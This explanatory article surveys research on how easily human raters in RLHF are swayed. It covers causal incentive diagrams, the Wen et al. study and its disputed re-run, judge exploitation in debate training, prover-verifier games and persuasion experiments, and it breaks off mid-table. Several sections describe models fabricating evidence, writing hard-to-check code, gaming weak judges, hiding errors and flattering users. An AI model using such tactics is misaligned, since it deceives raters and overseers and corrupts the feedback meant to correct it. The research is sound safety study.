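# How easily human raters are swayed, and what that says about models of human feedback

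## Ratings as a training signal, and why the rater's psychology matters

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people rate highly. Developers use it for qualities that nobody can write down as a formula, such as helpfulness or a sensible tone. The results therefore depend on the raters, who may rate an answer highly because it is correct, or because it is flattering and confidently worded.

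A rater is anyone whose judgement of an AI's output becomes a training signal. A rater's influenceability is how much an output can raise its own rating without improving what the rating should measure. Researchers have measured influenceability in paid evaluators, ordinary users, and language models that simulate users. Their measurements bear on an older theoretical prediction that a system trained on ratings will have an incentive to influence the people who give them.

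### How ratings become a reward

Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the method in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human judgements, usually by showing a person two answers to the same prompt and asking which is better, and use these to train a reward model. The reward model is a second network, often a modified copy of the first, that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number. Finally, the language model writes many answers to practice prompts, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. No person needs to read these answers, because the reward model stands in for the raters.

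The usual way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry formula. If answers $a$ and $b$ have scores $r_a$ and $r_b$, the formula gives the probability that a rater picks $a$:

$$P(a \text{ over } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_a - r_b)}}$$

Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead gives about 73%, and a two-point lead gives about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until its predicted choices match the recorded ones as closely as possible. The formula treats people's choices as noisy measurements of each answer's underlying strength.

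A reward model is fitted to raters' choices without using the reasons behind them. Suppose raters pick a padded answer over a plain one 73% of the time. The reward model will learn to score the padded answer about one point higher, whether the padding helped the raters or only impressed them. The language model will then learn to pad its answers.

RLHF is now one of several training stages. For mathematics and code, developers can often reward a model for passing an automatic check, and AI models supply some of the comparisons that people used to make. But Lambert reports that the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. Human ratings matter most where no automatic check exists, which is also where a rater's mistakes are hardest to notice.

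Ratings come from professional evaluators and ordinary users. Professionals produce most of the data for the best-known models. They compare answers using detailed instructions that the developer and a data vendor have agreed on, though whether they follow the instructions or their own tastes is an open question. Ordinary users have no instructions and usually rate a single answer with a thumbs up or thumbs down. They also wrote the prompt, often about something personal, so an answer can flatter them in more ways. Because of this risk, Lambert lists as unresolved whether the person who wrote a prompt should judge the answers.

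Some companies use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings only to compare models, while others train on them. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that used ChatGPT users' ratings as an extra reward signal. It withdrew the update within days because the model had begun to flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) names the ratings as a likely contributor, because user feedback sometimes favours more agreeable responses. The update changed several other things at once, so the episode can't show how much of the shift came from the ratings.

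### The incentive as a diagram

A causal influence diagram represents a decision problem with nodes and arrows. Each arrow means that one thing affects another. Some nodes stand for decisions, some for the utility that the decision-maker, or agent, maximises, and chance nodes for everything else that matters. The agent need not have a mind or wishes. A language model under training counts as an agent to the extent that the training selects for high utility.

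For a model that learns from ratings, the smallest useful diagram is a chain:

output → rater's belief about the output → rating

In an influence diagram of this process, the model's output is the decision node and the rating is the utility node. The rater's belief, for instance about whether the answer is correct, is a chance node between them.

To test whether an agent has an incentive to affect a variable such as that belief, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues asked whether the agent would gain from being able to set the variable at will (*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, 2019). Carey, Langlois and colleagues objected in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (2020) that this test includes things the agent has no means of bringing about. For example, a chess program would always have an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately. They proposed a narrower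 notion, which Tom Everitt and colleagues call the instrumental control incentive in *Agent Incentives* (2021). It requires that the agent's decision can affect the variable and that the agent's utility changes as a result.

The exact definition compares two situations. Let $U$ be the utility the agent gets from an optimal decision. Now imagine that the variable $X$ takes the value it would have had under some other decision $d$, while everything that does not run through $X$ stays as it was. Call the utility in that case $U_{X_d}$. There is an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if, for every optimal policy, some situation that can actually arise and some alternative $d$ give

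$$\mathbb{E}[U_{X_d}] \neq \mathbb{E}[U],$$

with both averages taken in that situation. In the rating example, one holds the answer fixed, swaps in the belief that a different answer would have produced, and looks at whether the expected rating moves.

In a diagram with a single decision, such an incentive is possible on a variable if and only if a directed path runs from the decision, through that variable, to a utility node. *Incentives from a causal perspective*, an Alignment Forum post, gives the example of Mr Jones, who cares about his grass and would like to control the weather, but whose decision has no effect on it. Similarly, a rater's tiredness at the start of a session may well affect the rating, but no answer can change it. The rater's belief lies on the path from the answer to the rating, so an incentive is possible there.

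Designers can sometimes remove the path. Carey and colleagues consider a system that selects social media posts to maximise clicks, where the posts change users' opinions and therefore what they click. If the designers instead reward the system for the clicks predicted from users' original opinions, changing those opinions no longer increases the reward. Replacing a live rater with a frozen reward model also changes which arrows belong in the diagram.

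### What the arrows leave out

Under the path criterion, there is no incentive if no path exists, regardless of the details, but an existing path shows only that some choice of numbers would produce the incentive. Everitt and colleagues distinguish the graph, which specifies only what affects what, from the model, which adds the probabilities. The chain from output to belief to rating is a graph, so it is the same for a rater whom nobody could fool and for one who believes everything.

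A toy calculation shows what the numbers do. Suppose a model has a wrong answer and can state it plainly or dress it up with a confident explanation. The rater believes the plain version with probability 0.4 and the dressed-up version with probability $0.4 + m$. Belief, in turn, raises the chance of a thumbs up by $s$. Dressing the answer up then raises the expected rating by

$$m \times s.$$

With $m = 0.3$ and $s = 0.6$, the gain is 0.18, or eighteen extra thumbs up for every hundred wrong answers. If confident wording doesn't change this rater's beliefs, $m$ is zero and so is the gain. The gain is also zero if the rater ignores correctness and rates only on politeness, because then $s$ is zero. In both cases the path can still be drawn, but it creates no incentive for confident wording.

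A model may have an incentive to influence the rater's belief and still not act on it. Suppose the rater also dislikes long answers, and the extra length lowers the expected rating by 0.25. A model that maximises ratings would then give the plain answer, because the longer one gains only 0.18 from its effect on the rater's belief. By the formal definition the incentive on belief remains, since the plain answer would still be rated higher if the rater held the belief that the longer answer would have produced.

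The quantities of interest, $m$ and $s$, are facts about people, so they can't be derived from the diagram. There is some direct evidence that $s$ is above zero. In the human study in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), priming people to hold different beliefs about an agent's capabilities changed their preferences by a statistically significant amount. Those beliefs were about the agent rather than about one answer, but the link from belief to rating is the same.

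Claims that rest on the path alone should be read with this in mind. *Reward hacking from a causal perspective*, another Alignment Forum post, considers training in which people can inspect a network's internal workings before giving feedback, and concludes that the agent still has an incentive to deceive or manipulate them. The path does remain after inspection, but inspection could shrink $m$ for false answers to almost nothing without changing the diagram.

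### Influence through belief is often honest

A correct answer with a clear explanation also earns its rating through the rater's belief. If outputs did not affect beliefs, ratings would carry no information about correctness. An instrumental control incentive on belief is therefore not, by itself, an incentive to manipulate. Ideally, a rater's belief would respond strongly to good evidence and very little to anything else.

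*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) separates the cases by comparing how good a system's behaviour looks to the rater with how good it really is. Behaviour that increases the rater's average overestimate or underestimate is misleading, and behaviour that reduces either is informing. "Deceptive inflation" is when a system looks better than a reference system and also causes more overestimation. These definitions need a true value to compare the rating with, and the diagram doesn't supply one.

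Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, point out that a system with no incentive to influence people's beliefs may still change them as a side effect. They call a variable "delicate" if it is hard to specify a reward for and vulnerable to deliberate pressure, and offer political beliefs as a possible example. They propose rewarding an agent only for effects that do not pass through the delicate variable. This suits a news feed that shifts its readers' politics, but it suits ratings less well because a rating reports the rater's belief about an answer.

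### Three pictures of the rater

Designing an RLHF algorithm requires assuming a rater model, an account of how a person turns an output into a rating. Hatgis-Kessell (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, notes that this assumption may be implicit and that a poor model risks teaching the system the wrong reward. Rater models fall roughly into three kinds.

The simplest model of a human rater assumes that the rater is accurate apart from random noise. The rater sometimes picks the worse answer, more often when the two are close in quality, but the way the answers are presented doesn't bias these errors. With enough comparisons, the noise averages out and the choices are enough to identify the best behaviour.

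A rater may instead be limited by what they can see or foresee. Lang and colleagues model this by keeping the noisy choice but replacing the true value of each output with the value the rater expects, given a partial view. In their example, an assistant installs software and can hide error messages. When the log doesn't mention a package, the rater assigns some probability to the assistant having hidden a failed installation. If that probability is low enough, hiding errors gets more reward than showing them. Lang and colleagues calculated the probability at which the best policy should switch from hiding errors to showing them, and policies they trained on a synthetic rater switched at exactly that point.

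The third kind of rater can be persuaded, so an answer's wording can change the rating even when the evidence the rater sees stays the same. Lang and colleagues deliberately leave persuasion out, and what their rater sees depends only on the state of the world. They mention as a further problem an AI that manages someone's assets and falsely assures them that the assets are growing. A real person can fit more than one of these descriptions, depending on the task and the time available.

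### Two rates that are easy to confuse

Experiments on raters mostly report one of two figures. The approval rate is the share of all outputs, right or wrong, that raters accept or rate positively. The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that raters accept as correct.

Take ten answers, six right and four wrong. A rater accepts five of the right ones and one of the wrong ones, for an approval rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 25%. After some further training the approval rate climbs to 80%. At least two quite different stories fit that rise:

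| | Right answers | Right ones accepted | Wrong ones accepted | Approval rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6 | 5 | 1 of 4 | 60% | 25% |
| After: more convincing errors | 6 | 5 | 3 of 4 | 80% | 75% |
| After: fewer errors | 8 | 7 | 1 of 2 | 80% | 50% |

In the middle row, the model is no more accurate than before, and the whole gain comes from wrong answers that the rater now approves. In the bottom row, the model has corrected two of the errors the rater used to catch, a real improvement that the approval rate doesn't distinguish from the gain in the middle row.

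The false positive rate is a better measure, but it can also mislead. It doubles in the bottom row even though the rater accepts the same single wrong answer as before and that answer is no more persuasive. The rate rises because the easy errors are gone, so the hard one makes up a larger share of the remaining wrong answers. A higher false positive rate is evidence of more convincing errors only if the wrong answers before and after are about equally hard to catch. Computing the rate also requires knowing which answers were wrong. Experimenters can choose questions with known answers, but a company collecting thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from its users generally has only the approval rate.

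## Paid evaluators judging a model trained on human approval, and the disputed re-run

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained small language models with RLHF on a reading task and a programming task. They gave paid evaluators a few minutes to judge each output, then compared the verdicts with the truth. After training, the outputs were hardly more accurate, but the evaluators approved more of them and accepted a much larger share of the wrong ones (the false positive rate). Another group later re-ran part of the training, found serious faults in it, and got the opposite result after fixing them. The two groups disagreed about what the original experiment had shown.

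### True correctness, human judgement and the training proxy

The study keeps three kinds of reward apart:

- True correctness, $R^*$, is 1 for a right output and 0 for a wrong one. Establishing it usually takes experts with plenty of time, so developers can rarely afford it at scale.
- Human judgement, $R^{\text{human}}$, is the verdict of one person working against the clock.
- The training proxy, $R^{\text{train}}$, is the automatic score that the learning algorithm maximises, usually from a reward model.

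A model can raise $R^{\text{train}}$ in ways that would not fool a person. One summarising model, for example, learned to score well on an automatic measure while producing barely readable text. Fooling people is harder because the model gets no human judgments during training, and a trick that works on the proxy must also work on people. Wen and colleagues call it "unintended sophistry" when this happens under ordinary training, without any developer aiming for it. They use "intended sophistry" for misleading behaviour that researchers plant on purpose, for instance by telling a model to deceive people or by training it to write insecure code on a secret cue. The later dispute is mostly about whether Wen and colleagues' own training was standard practice, as they present it.

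The reading task uses QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Three to five people with no time limit determined the correct answer to each question. Wen and his co-authors kept two of the four answer options, the correct one and the wrong one with the most votes. The language model picks an option and writes an argument for it.

The programming task uses APPS, a set of algorithmic problems. The problems have an average of 34 unit tests each, and each test runs a program on a given input and checks the output against the expected one. A program counts as correct only if it passes every test for its problem.

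For the reading task, the experimenters built two reward models. They trained the task-specific one on human judgments of answers and arguments about such passages, taken from an earlier study that set no time limit. They trained the general one on data from ChatbotArena, a website where visitors type a prompt and pick the better of two models' answers.

The researchers had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model for the programming task, so they watched how the evaluators, who were programmers, worked in a pilot study. The evaluators mostly wrote simple tests, 2.4 per program on average, and avoided complicated inputs. The researchers therefore used a proxy that gives full reward to any program that passes the two easiest official tests. This crude proxy matched the evaluators' verdicts better than true correctness did. Its correlation with their verdicts was 0.59, compared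 with 0.49 for true correctness, and was not far below the 0.63 between one evaluator and another.

### The evaluators and their pay

For the reading task, the experimenters hired 45 people through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and kept 35. All were native English speakers, and most described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students. For the programming task, they hired 20 people, mainly students of computer science or electronic engineering, and kept 10. Every candidate first judged ten practice items. The experimenters dropped readers with very low accuracy, especially those who agreed blindly with the model, and programmers who cheated or tested carelessly. This screening removed some of the most easily led people, so the study probably understates how often an unscreened pool would accept wrong answers.

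For each task, the evaluators judged outputs from both the initial and the trained model on 250 questions, without knowing which model had produced each output. Nobody judged the same question twice. The readers had three minutes per item, with the passage on the screen. The programmers had ten minutes and could write their own tests and run the program, but the interface stopped them from copying the code into ChatGPT.

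Evaluators rated their confidence that the output was correct as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. Only ratings above 50% counted as approval, so a rating of 50%, meaning "unsure", counted as a rejection.

Readers earned 3 dollars for a correct verdict and 1.50 otherwise. The programmers' pay also depended on confidence: 9 dollars for being right at full confidence, 4 for being right at 75%, 2 for "unsure", 2 for being wrong at 75%, and 1 for being wrong at full confidence. If $p$ is the chance that a programmer's verdict is right, the expected pay in dollars is

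$$\text{full confidence: } 1 + 8p \qquad \text{75\%: } 2 + 2p \qquad \text{unsure: } 2.$$

Claiming full confidence has the highest expected pay whenever $p$, the chance that the evaluator's verdict is right, is above one sixth. Anyone who picks the likelier of two verdicts has a $p$ of at least one half, so full confidence was always the best-paid choice on average. Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage "unsure" answers, and they warn readers not to treat the confidence levels as true probabilities. The scheme did reward evaluators for being right and never for being agreeable, which many real rating jobs can't guarantee.

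### More approval without more accuracy

| Setting | Change in approval rate | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate | Evaluators whose error rate rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% | 71% |
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% | 76% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% | 90% |

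Correctness barely moved. Under the general reward it fell by 1.8 points, as Wen and colleagues report, while approval rose by 9.4.

The error rate counts both wrong outputs that evaluators accepted and right ones they rejected. With the task-specific reward, it ended at 58.5% on questions with two options, where guessing would give 50%. The false positive rates for reading, 65% and 70%, were also above 50%, so the arguments must have led many people towards the wrong option.

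The experimenters calculated the false positive rate only on questions that the initial and the trained model both got wrong, so that a change in the mix of errors wouldn't inflate it. They balanced right and wrong outputs among the 200 questions where the two models were equally correct, so each rate is based on about a hundred questions. That sample is large enough to take a jump of 18 or 24 points seriously, but too small for the decimals to be meaningful.

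Most evaluators did worse on the trained model's outputs than on the initial model's, so a few gullible people didn't produce the whole effect. A paired test on the evaluators' individual error rates gave p-values of 0.003 for both reading settings and 0.049 for programming. The programming result is the least certain because it comes from only ten people, although nine of them did worse on the trained model's outputs.

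The experimenters also checked whether people had tried less hard when judging the trained model. Readers used the full three minutes with both models. Programmers made more mistakes on the trained model's programs even though they spent slightly longer on them (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, with more variety among them.

After the model was trained, readers accepted more wrong answers at 100% confidence, while programmers mostly accepted wrong programs at 75%. The experimenters guess that programmers know how hard it is to be sure a program has no bugs. This caution cost them money under the pay scheme, which suggests they were reporting roughly what they believed.

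### Tactics in the wrong outputs

On the reading task, both the initial and the trained model made up evidence. The initial model's fabrications were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, and evaluators noticed. The trained model's were more convincing. In one case, it supported a wrong answer about open-access journals with what looked like quotes from economic studies, including sums in millions of dollars, and the evaluator agreed because of the statistics. It also quoted real fragments of the passage that seemed to support the wrong option, which can mislead even a person who checks the quotation.

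The initial model often argued for one option and then drifted into defending the other, and evaluators noticed. The trained model stuck to its choice. Its reasoning could still be bad, but the flaws were harder to see, such as one false causal link near the end of a chain of plausible steps.

The programs misled people differently. In one example, both models wrote an incorrect program. The initial model's program passed 58.3% of the official tests, and the trained model's passed 26.8%. The initial model had split its program into clearly named parts, so an evaluator could quickly find the faulty one. The trained model had written a tangle of nested loops and conditions. Its evaluator gave up on reading the code and wrote tests instead, and the program passed all of them.

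Measurements across the incorrect programs fit this example. After training, these programs had fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow. They also had fewer of the snippets that evaluators look for first, such as code that crashes when a list is shorter than expected. Some passed every one of the three to five tests that an evaluator wrote.

It isn't very surprising that the programs passed those tests, because the proxy rewarded passing two easy tests and evaluators judged programs by writing a few easy tests of their own. Training on the proxy was therefore close to practising for the evaluators, although their own tests weren't used in training. The reward also didn't explicitly favour code that is hard to read. Whether the tangled style helped to earn reward or arose by accident, it pushed people towards the kind of checking they were worst at.

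### A control trained on true correctness

The experimenters repeated the training with $R^*$ as the reward to see whether any training of this kind would have the same effect. The reading model earned reward only for picking the right option, and the programming model only for passing all the official tests. Evaluators then judged outputs on 160 of the original 250 questions.

Correctness went up this time. Approval rose slightly or fell, and the false positive rate increased much less than under the proxies. Programmers became more confident and better calibrated. Readers often chose "unsure", because the model had learned to pick the right option without learning to argue for it.

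Wen and colleagues conclude that the imperfect proxy leads the model to exploit human weaknesses. The programming control supports this fairly well, since its two rewards differ only in how many tests a program must pass. The reading control is harder to interpret because its reward ignores the argument, and so doesn't train the model to argue persuasively for either right or wrong answers. This control therefore can't separate the effect of using a flawed judge from the effect of judging arguments at all. A fairer comparison would have rewarded arguments according to a judge who had read the passage carefully.

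The experimenters also tried to detect the misleading outputs with a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property of a network's output from its internal activations. In earlier work, a probe had detected the bad programs of a "sleeper agent", a model trained to write flawed code when it saw a trigger, with a score of 99.3% on a scale where 50% is guessing. A similar probe did little better than guessing on the RLHF model's incorrect programs. A detector that works on deliberately trained deception may therefore miss unintended errors, so human evaluators can't count on one for help.

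### Stories cut short and a reward model without the story

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll set out to extend the study by replacing human feedback with AI feedback. They first ran the original code on the reading task with the general reward model, and initially reproduced the original pattern, in which the proxy reward rose and accuracy slipped. But their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The starting model that came with the code already answered B in 88.5% of cases. These results led them to examine the code, and they reported what they found in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, published in the blog track of the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026.

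The code cut each story off after 482 tokens. Llama 2, the base model, can take 4,096, though many of the stories were too long even for that. Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full story, the cut story and the question, and asked whether the cut story contained enough to determine the answer. The result was no for 86 to 88% of questions.

GPT-4o seems to have been a competent reader, since it chose the right option for at least 92% of the questions when it had the full story. But it had to apply a strict standard when judging whether the cut story settled the answer "unambiguously". A few opening paragraphs can make one option likelier without settling the answer, and the wording of the options may also contain clues. If the control trained on $R^*$ used the same cut stories, its gain in correctness would mean that there was still something to learn. Still, a model that usually lacks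 the relevant part of a story has little chance of learning to answer from evidence. It can only support its answer by making evidence up, so the invented quotations look less like a strategy it found through RLHF than the only option it had.

The second fault is that the reward model never received the story. It scored an answer from the question, the two options and the model's argument, so it could only use plausibility to assess whether a quotation was real or the chosen option was right. The task-specific reward model lacked the story both when it learned from human verdicts and when it scored answers.

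In the earlier diagram's terms, the proxy's "belief" about an answer could depend on the argument but hardly at all on the truth, and a well-written false argument would then score about the same as a well-written true one.

Chandna and colleagues write that the original publication never mentions these features of the set-up. That isn't quite right for the reward model, because an appendix table lists the reward model's inputs as the question, options, answer and argument, with no passage. But the table also omits the passage from the language model's inputs, although the code gave that model a shortened story, so a reader could easily have taken both entries for abbreviations.

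### The corrected run

In the corrected run, both the language model and the reward model received the full story, which required replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, a base model that could take longer inputs. The language model was also prompted to reason before answering, whereas in the original run it answered first and then justified its choice. The reward model's new instructions were to judge whether the answer was correct and to distrust any quotation not marked as a word-for-word match with the story.

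In the re-run, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%. The proxy reward rose too, so training on the proxy now improved the model at the task. The answers were split fairly evenly between A and B.

For the programming task, the critics inspected the experiment's code but did not run a corrected version. They found that the set-up cut off the problem description in roughly a third of cases and limited programs to 384 tokens. A tight limit might reward dense code, which would help explain why evaluators found the programs hard to read. In a version posted on the forum LessWrong in December 2025, the critics added that they would be somewhat surprised if these limits accounted for most of the programming effect.

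They accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and that this has happened in products trained on users' ratings. But they doubt whether the original experiment shows how much this happens in a standard pipeline that uses paid annotators.

### The reply from the original authors

The LessWrong version includes a reply from the original researchers. They say the flaws in the reward models were part of the design, since the work was a "model organism", a system built to have a problem so that researchers can study it. They write that they did not intend the models to deceive human evaluators. They did not prompt the models to deceive, train them on examples of deception or explicitly reward it. They add that many ordinary rewards can be exploited, and that a flawed reward model differs enough from a real person for the effect on people to count as unintended.

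They argue that the setup is realistic because popular training software often truncates inputs, and while the largest laboratories may have the resources to process long inputs, many other companies may not. They also withheld the story from the reward model to imitate raters who don't have time to check every claim against a long article. They grant that intention is a matter of degree and that people may reasonably draw the line elsewhere.

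The point about limited time has some merit, since a passage of 5,000 tokens is nearly 4,000 words, more than most people can read in three minutes, and much real rating is done in a hurry. But even a hurried reader can search the passage for a quoted sentence. The reward model couldn't, so it had less information than the people it stood in for. As Chandna and colleagues point out, the evaluators in the earlier study, whose verdicts trained the task-specific reward model, had further help. In some conditions they heard a debate between two sides, and a tool checked quotations against the text.

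The reply is harder to reconcile with the original paper, in which Wen and colleagues contrasted their work with an earlier study that used "brittle rewards designed to be hacked" and described their own pipeline as standard and innocuous. A reward model deliberately built without access to the story is closer to the earlier study. The general need to save computing power also doesn't explain why the code used less than an eighth of the length that Llama 2 could handle.

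The reply's more modest claim, that developers make mistakes like these and may not notice them, is easier to defend. A company that trained a model on cut-off documents, with a judge that couldn't check the answers, might well see the model's approval rate rise and mistake that for progress. It would then be fair to call the sophistry unintended, because the developers would have been trying to improve the model and made it more convincing by accident.

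### What the re-run leaves open

The re-run measured accuracy and proxy reward but had no human evaluators, so it doesn't show whether people would accept more or fewer of the corrected model's wrong answers. That model still gets 28% of the questions wrong, and its training gave it a good deal of practice at writing arguments that a judge rates highly, so its remaining errors might be very convincing. The critics reasonably treat exploiting the reward model as a precondition for misleading people, but a model could do both while becoming more accurate.

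The corrected run also covers only one of the three settings. The critics see no reason why the task-specific reward model wouldn't have the same problem, since it also lacked the story. That inference is fair but untested, partly because each run took eight high-end graphics processors about three days.

A further experiment by the critics casts doubt on their summary, which attributes the original reward hacking "entirely" to the two faults. The corrected run had changed several things at once, so they restored the two faults but kept the other changes, including the switch to Llama 3.1. If the faults alone had caused the reward hacking, it should have returned. Accuracy fell to little better than guessing, but the reward hacking did not return. The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that the model can't learn the task without the full story, and that something else, perhaps Llama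 2 or the older prompts, was also needed to produce the original pattern.

Chandna and colleagues answer that this would only make the original result fragile in another way. If the result disappears with a newer base model, it may not generalise across models, and if it disappears with more realistic prompts, it may not persist after ordinary engineering changes. Either problem would be a good reason not to apply the figures to current systems, though it would not show that truncation was the cause.

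The critics also define reward hacking more narrowly than Wen and colleagues did. They count it as present when the proxy reward rises and accuracy falls, whereas Wen and colleagues looked for a rise in human approval out of proportion to any gain in correctness. A model whose accuracy stayed near chance while its arguments became more persuasive would be reward hacking under the original definition but not under the critics'. With the faults restored, accuracy did stay near chance, and only human evaluators could have shown whether the arguments had become more persuasive.

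### Accepting wrong answers and learning to exploit that

The original study supports two claims, and the re-run affects them very differently.

One is that thirty-five experienced readers and ten student programmers, all screened, trained and paid to be right, accepted many wrong outputs when they had only a few minutes for each. The faults in the training code don't affect this result, because the readers could see the passage even though the reward model could not, and the outputs were wrong whatever had produced them. The comparison between models also holds for these two batches of wrong outputs. On the same questions, the same pool of people found one batch much more convincing than the other. So the way a wrong answer is written can change its acceptance rate by around twenty points.

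How far this extends to other raters is less certain. The study did not vary the evaluators' time limit or skill, and they gave only a verdict of right or wrong. People with an hour per passage would presumably catch more invented quotations. The people who settled QuALITY's official answers had no time limit, and the experiment depends on their being mostly right.

The other claim is that ordinary RLHF teaches models to exploit these weaknesses. The re-run puts this in serious doubt for the reading task. Both reading results came from a reward model that couldn't check answers and a language model that mostly couldn't find them. In the one setting that anyone has corrected, training made the model more accurate. The 24-point rise in the false positive rate is therefore a poor estimate of what standard RLHF does, and weak evidence that models act on an incentive to mislead.

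The programming result is more solid. Its proxy was deliberately limited, as the publication openly explained. The cut-off problem descriptions and the length limit may have contributed to the result, but nobody has re-run the training without them. Developers could also plausibly make the mistake of rewarding programs for passing a couple of easy tests. Still, the sample is only ten students, and the proxy was a fixed rule that imitated human checking, whereas standard RLHF would use a reward model trained on human ratings.

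More recent work shows that a model can learn to exploit a judge even when the judge sees the whole question and the whole visible solution. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge gave eight independent verdicts on each solution, and the share of favourable verdicts was the reward. On its own, the judge could solve about two thirds of the problems, slightly more than the model could at the start of training, but the model soon overtook it.

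The reward kept rising while accuracy peaked at about 73% and then declined. The judge's verdicts became steadily less related to the truth as the model learned to produce wrong solutions that the judge accepted. When the model trained against the official answers instead, accuracy peaked at about 77%, so the model still had room to improve on these problems. A judge can evidently be exploited because it is weaker than the model it judges, even when no evidence is hidden from it.

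Adding a critic, a second player rewarded for convincing the judge that the solution was wrong, kept the verdicts reliable for much longer and raised the peak to about 75%. But this worked only with a word limit. In early trials without one, the critic wrote longer and longer objections until it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments whether or not they were sound.

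Kenton and colleagues cite the original study as evidence that RLHF can reward convincing but flawed outputs. Their own experiment makes it more plausible that a model will learn to exploit a weak judge even when the set-up is sound. But it had no human raters, so it can't show whether the wrong solutions that misled Flash Lite would also have misled a person.

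## People facing answers built to convince them of something false

Researchers at OpenAI tested whether wrong answers that mislead a weak AI judge also mislead people. They trained a model to write wrong solutions that a smaller model would accept, then showed those solutions to people. In another experiment, a chatbot argued for wrong answers in a paid quiz. In a third, nobody tried to mislead the participants, who checked the ordinary mistakes of a system they knew was right most of the time.

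### Errors hidden in a worked solution

A model trained only to reach correct answers may write solutions that people struggle to follow. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, tried to fix this with a game between two language models. The prover writes a step-by-step solution to a school mathematics problem. The verifier, whose initial training took about a thousandth of the computing power used for the prover's, scores how likely the solution is to be correct.

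The prover's prompt assigns it a helpful or a sneaky role. In both roles, it earns reward for solutions that the verifier scores highly, but these must be correct in the helpful role and wrong in the sneaky one. The sneaky prompt asks for a subtle flaw that changes the answer.

The game runs in rounds. First the verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using problems whose answers the researchers know. The prover then writes a batch of solutions to each problem. If $V'$ is the verifier's score for a solution minus the batch average, the reward is

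$$R = \begin{cases} V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and the solution fits the role} \\ -V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and it does not} \\ -1 & \text{if } V' \le 0. \end{cases}$$

A sneaky prover therefore does best with a wrong solution that looks better than its other attempts. The next verifier trains on these solutions too, so old tricks stop working and the prover needs new ones. Ideally, the helpful prover ends up writing only correct solutions, and the verifier accepts all of them and rejects every wrong solution that a similar model could write. A human rater who did as well would have a false positive rate of zero, even against a skilled opponent.

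Early verifiers accepted solutions that no attentive person would. One solution to a problem about unsold lemonade discussed the meaning of the word "lemonade" and whether relatives had pressured the seller. Later errors were better hidden. OpenAI's short account of the study, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), gives an example in which Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. In round 1, the sneaky prover multiplied 5 by 9 and got 36 instead of 45. In round 3, it gave Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 and her father's as 75. This arithmetic is correct, so a reader will notice the error only by comparing the solution with the question.

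The main human test covered the helpful prover. Seventy-five contractors had 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was valid, without a calculator or scratch paper. They gave 15,983 verdicts on a balanced mix of right and wrong solutions, and were faster and more accurate on solutions from later rounds. By the end they did as well as they had with the untrained model's solutions, although the trained prover solved many more problems.

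OpenAI reports that people made nearly twice as many errors when judging solutions from a model trained only for correct answers as they did with solutions from less heavily trained models. Nobody had rewarded that model for misleading people, so raters can make more errors simply because the text becomes harder to read.

The evidence on the sneaky prover is thinner and comes from an earlier pilot in which ten contractors had one minute per solution. They labelled a fairly high share of the sneaky solutions correctly, but that share fell as training went on. Kirchner and colleagues plot the decline without stating the percentages. They call the pilot potentially flawed because the contractors saw the rounds in order, over about a month. Fatigue could explain the decline, but practice probably doesn't, since it should have made the contractors better at spotting errors.

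The same pilot included a variant closer to ordinary RLHF, in which the prover had no sneaky role and its reward was the verifier's score. The contractors' accuracy didn't change significantly over three rounds. The pilot suggests that tricks developed against a small model can also work on people, at least when the training deliberately rewards errors, but it gives no usable estimate of how often. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) extends the method by training a separate model to rewrite finished solutions so that they are easier to check, but it leaves human tests to future work.

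### A partner who argues for one answer

Unlike a written solution, a chatbot can respond to a reader's doubts. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, tested persuasion in live conversation. Of 1,242 people recruited online, 888 took a ten-question quiz and could earn money for correct answers. About a fifth of the quiz takers worked alone. The rest chatted about each question with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human persuader, who earned money for getting them to choose a particular answer.

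Each question had two options, and the partner was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong one. Quiz takers knew that the partner could be a person or an AI and might not be helpful. The questions covered trivia, forecasts and "illusions", many of which had an invented wrong option. One was whether the first person on the moon was Neil Armstrong or Lassie Armstrong.

| Partner | Argued for | Quiz takers who chose that answer | Correct answers | Change from working alone |
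|---|---|---|---|---|
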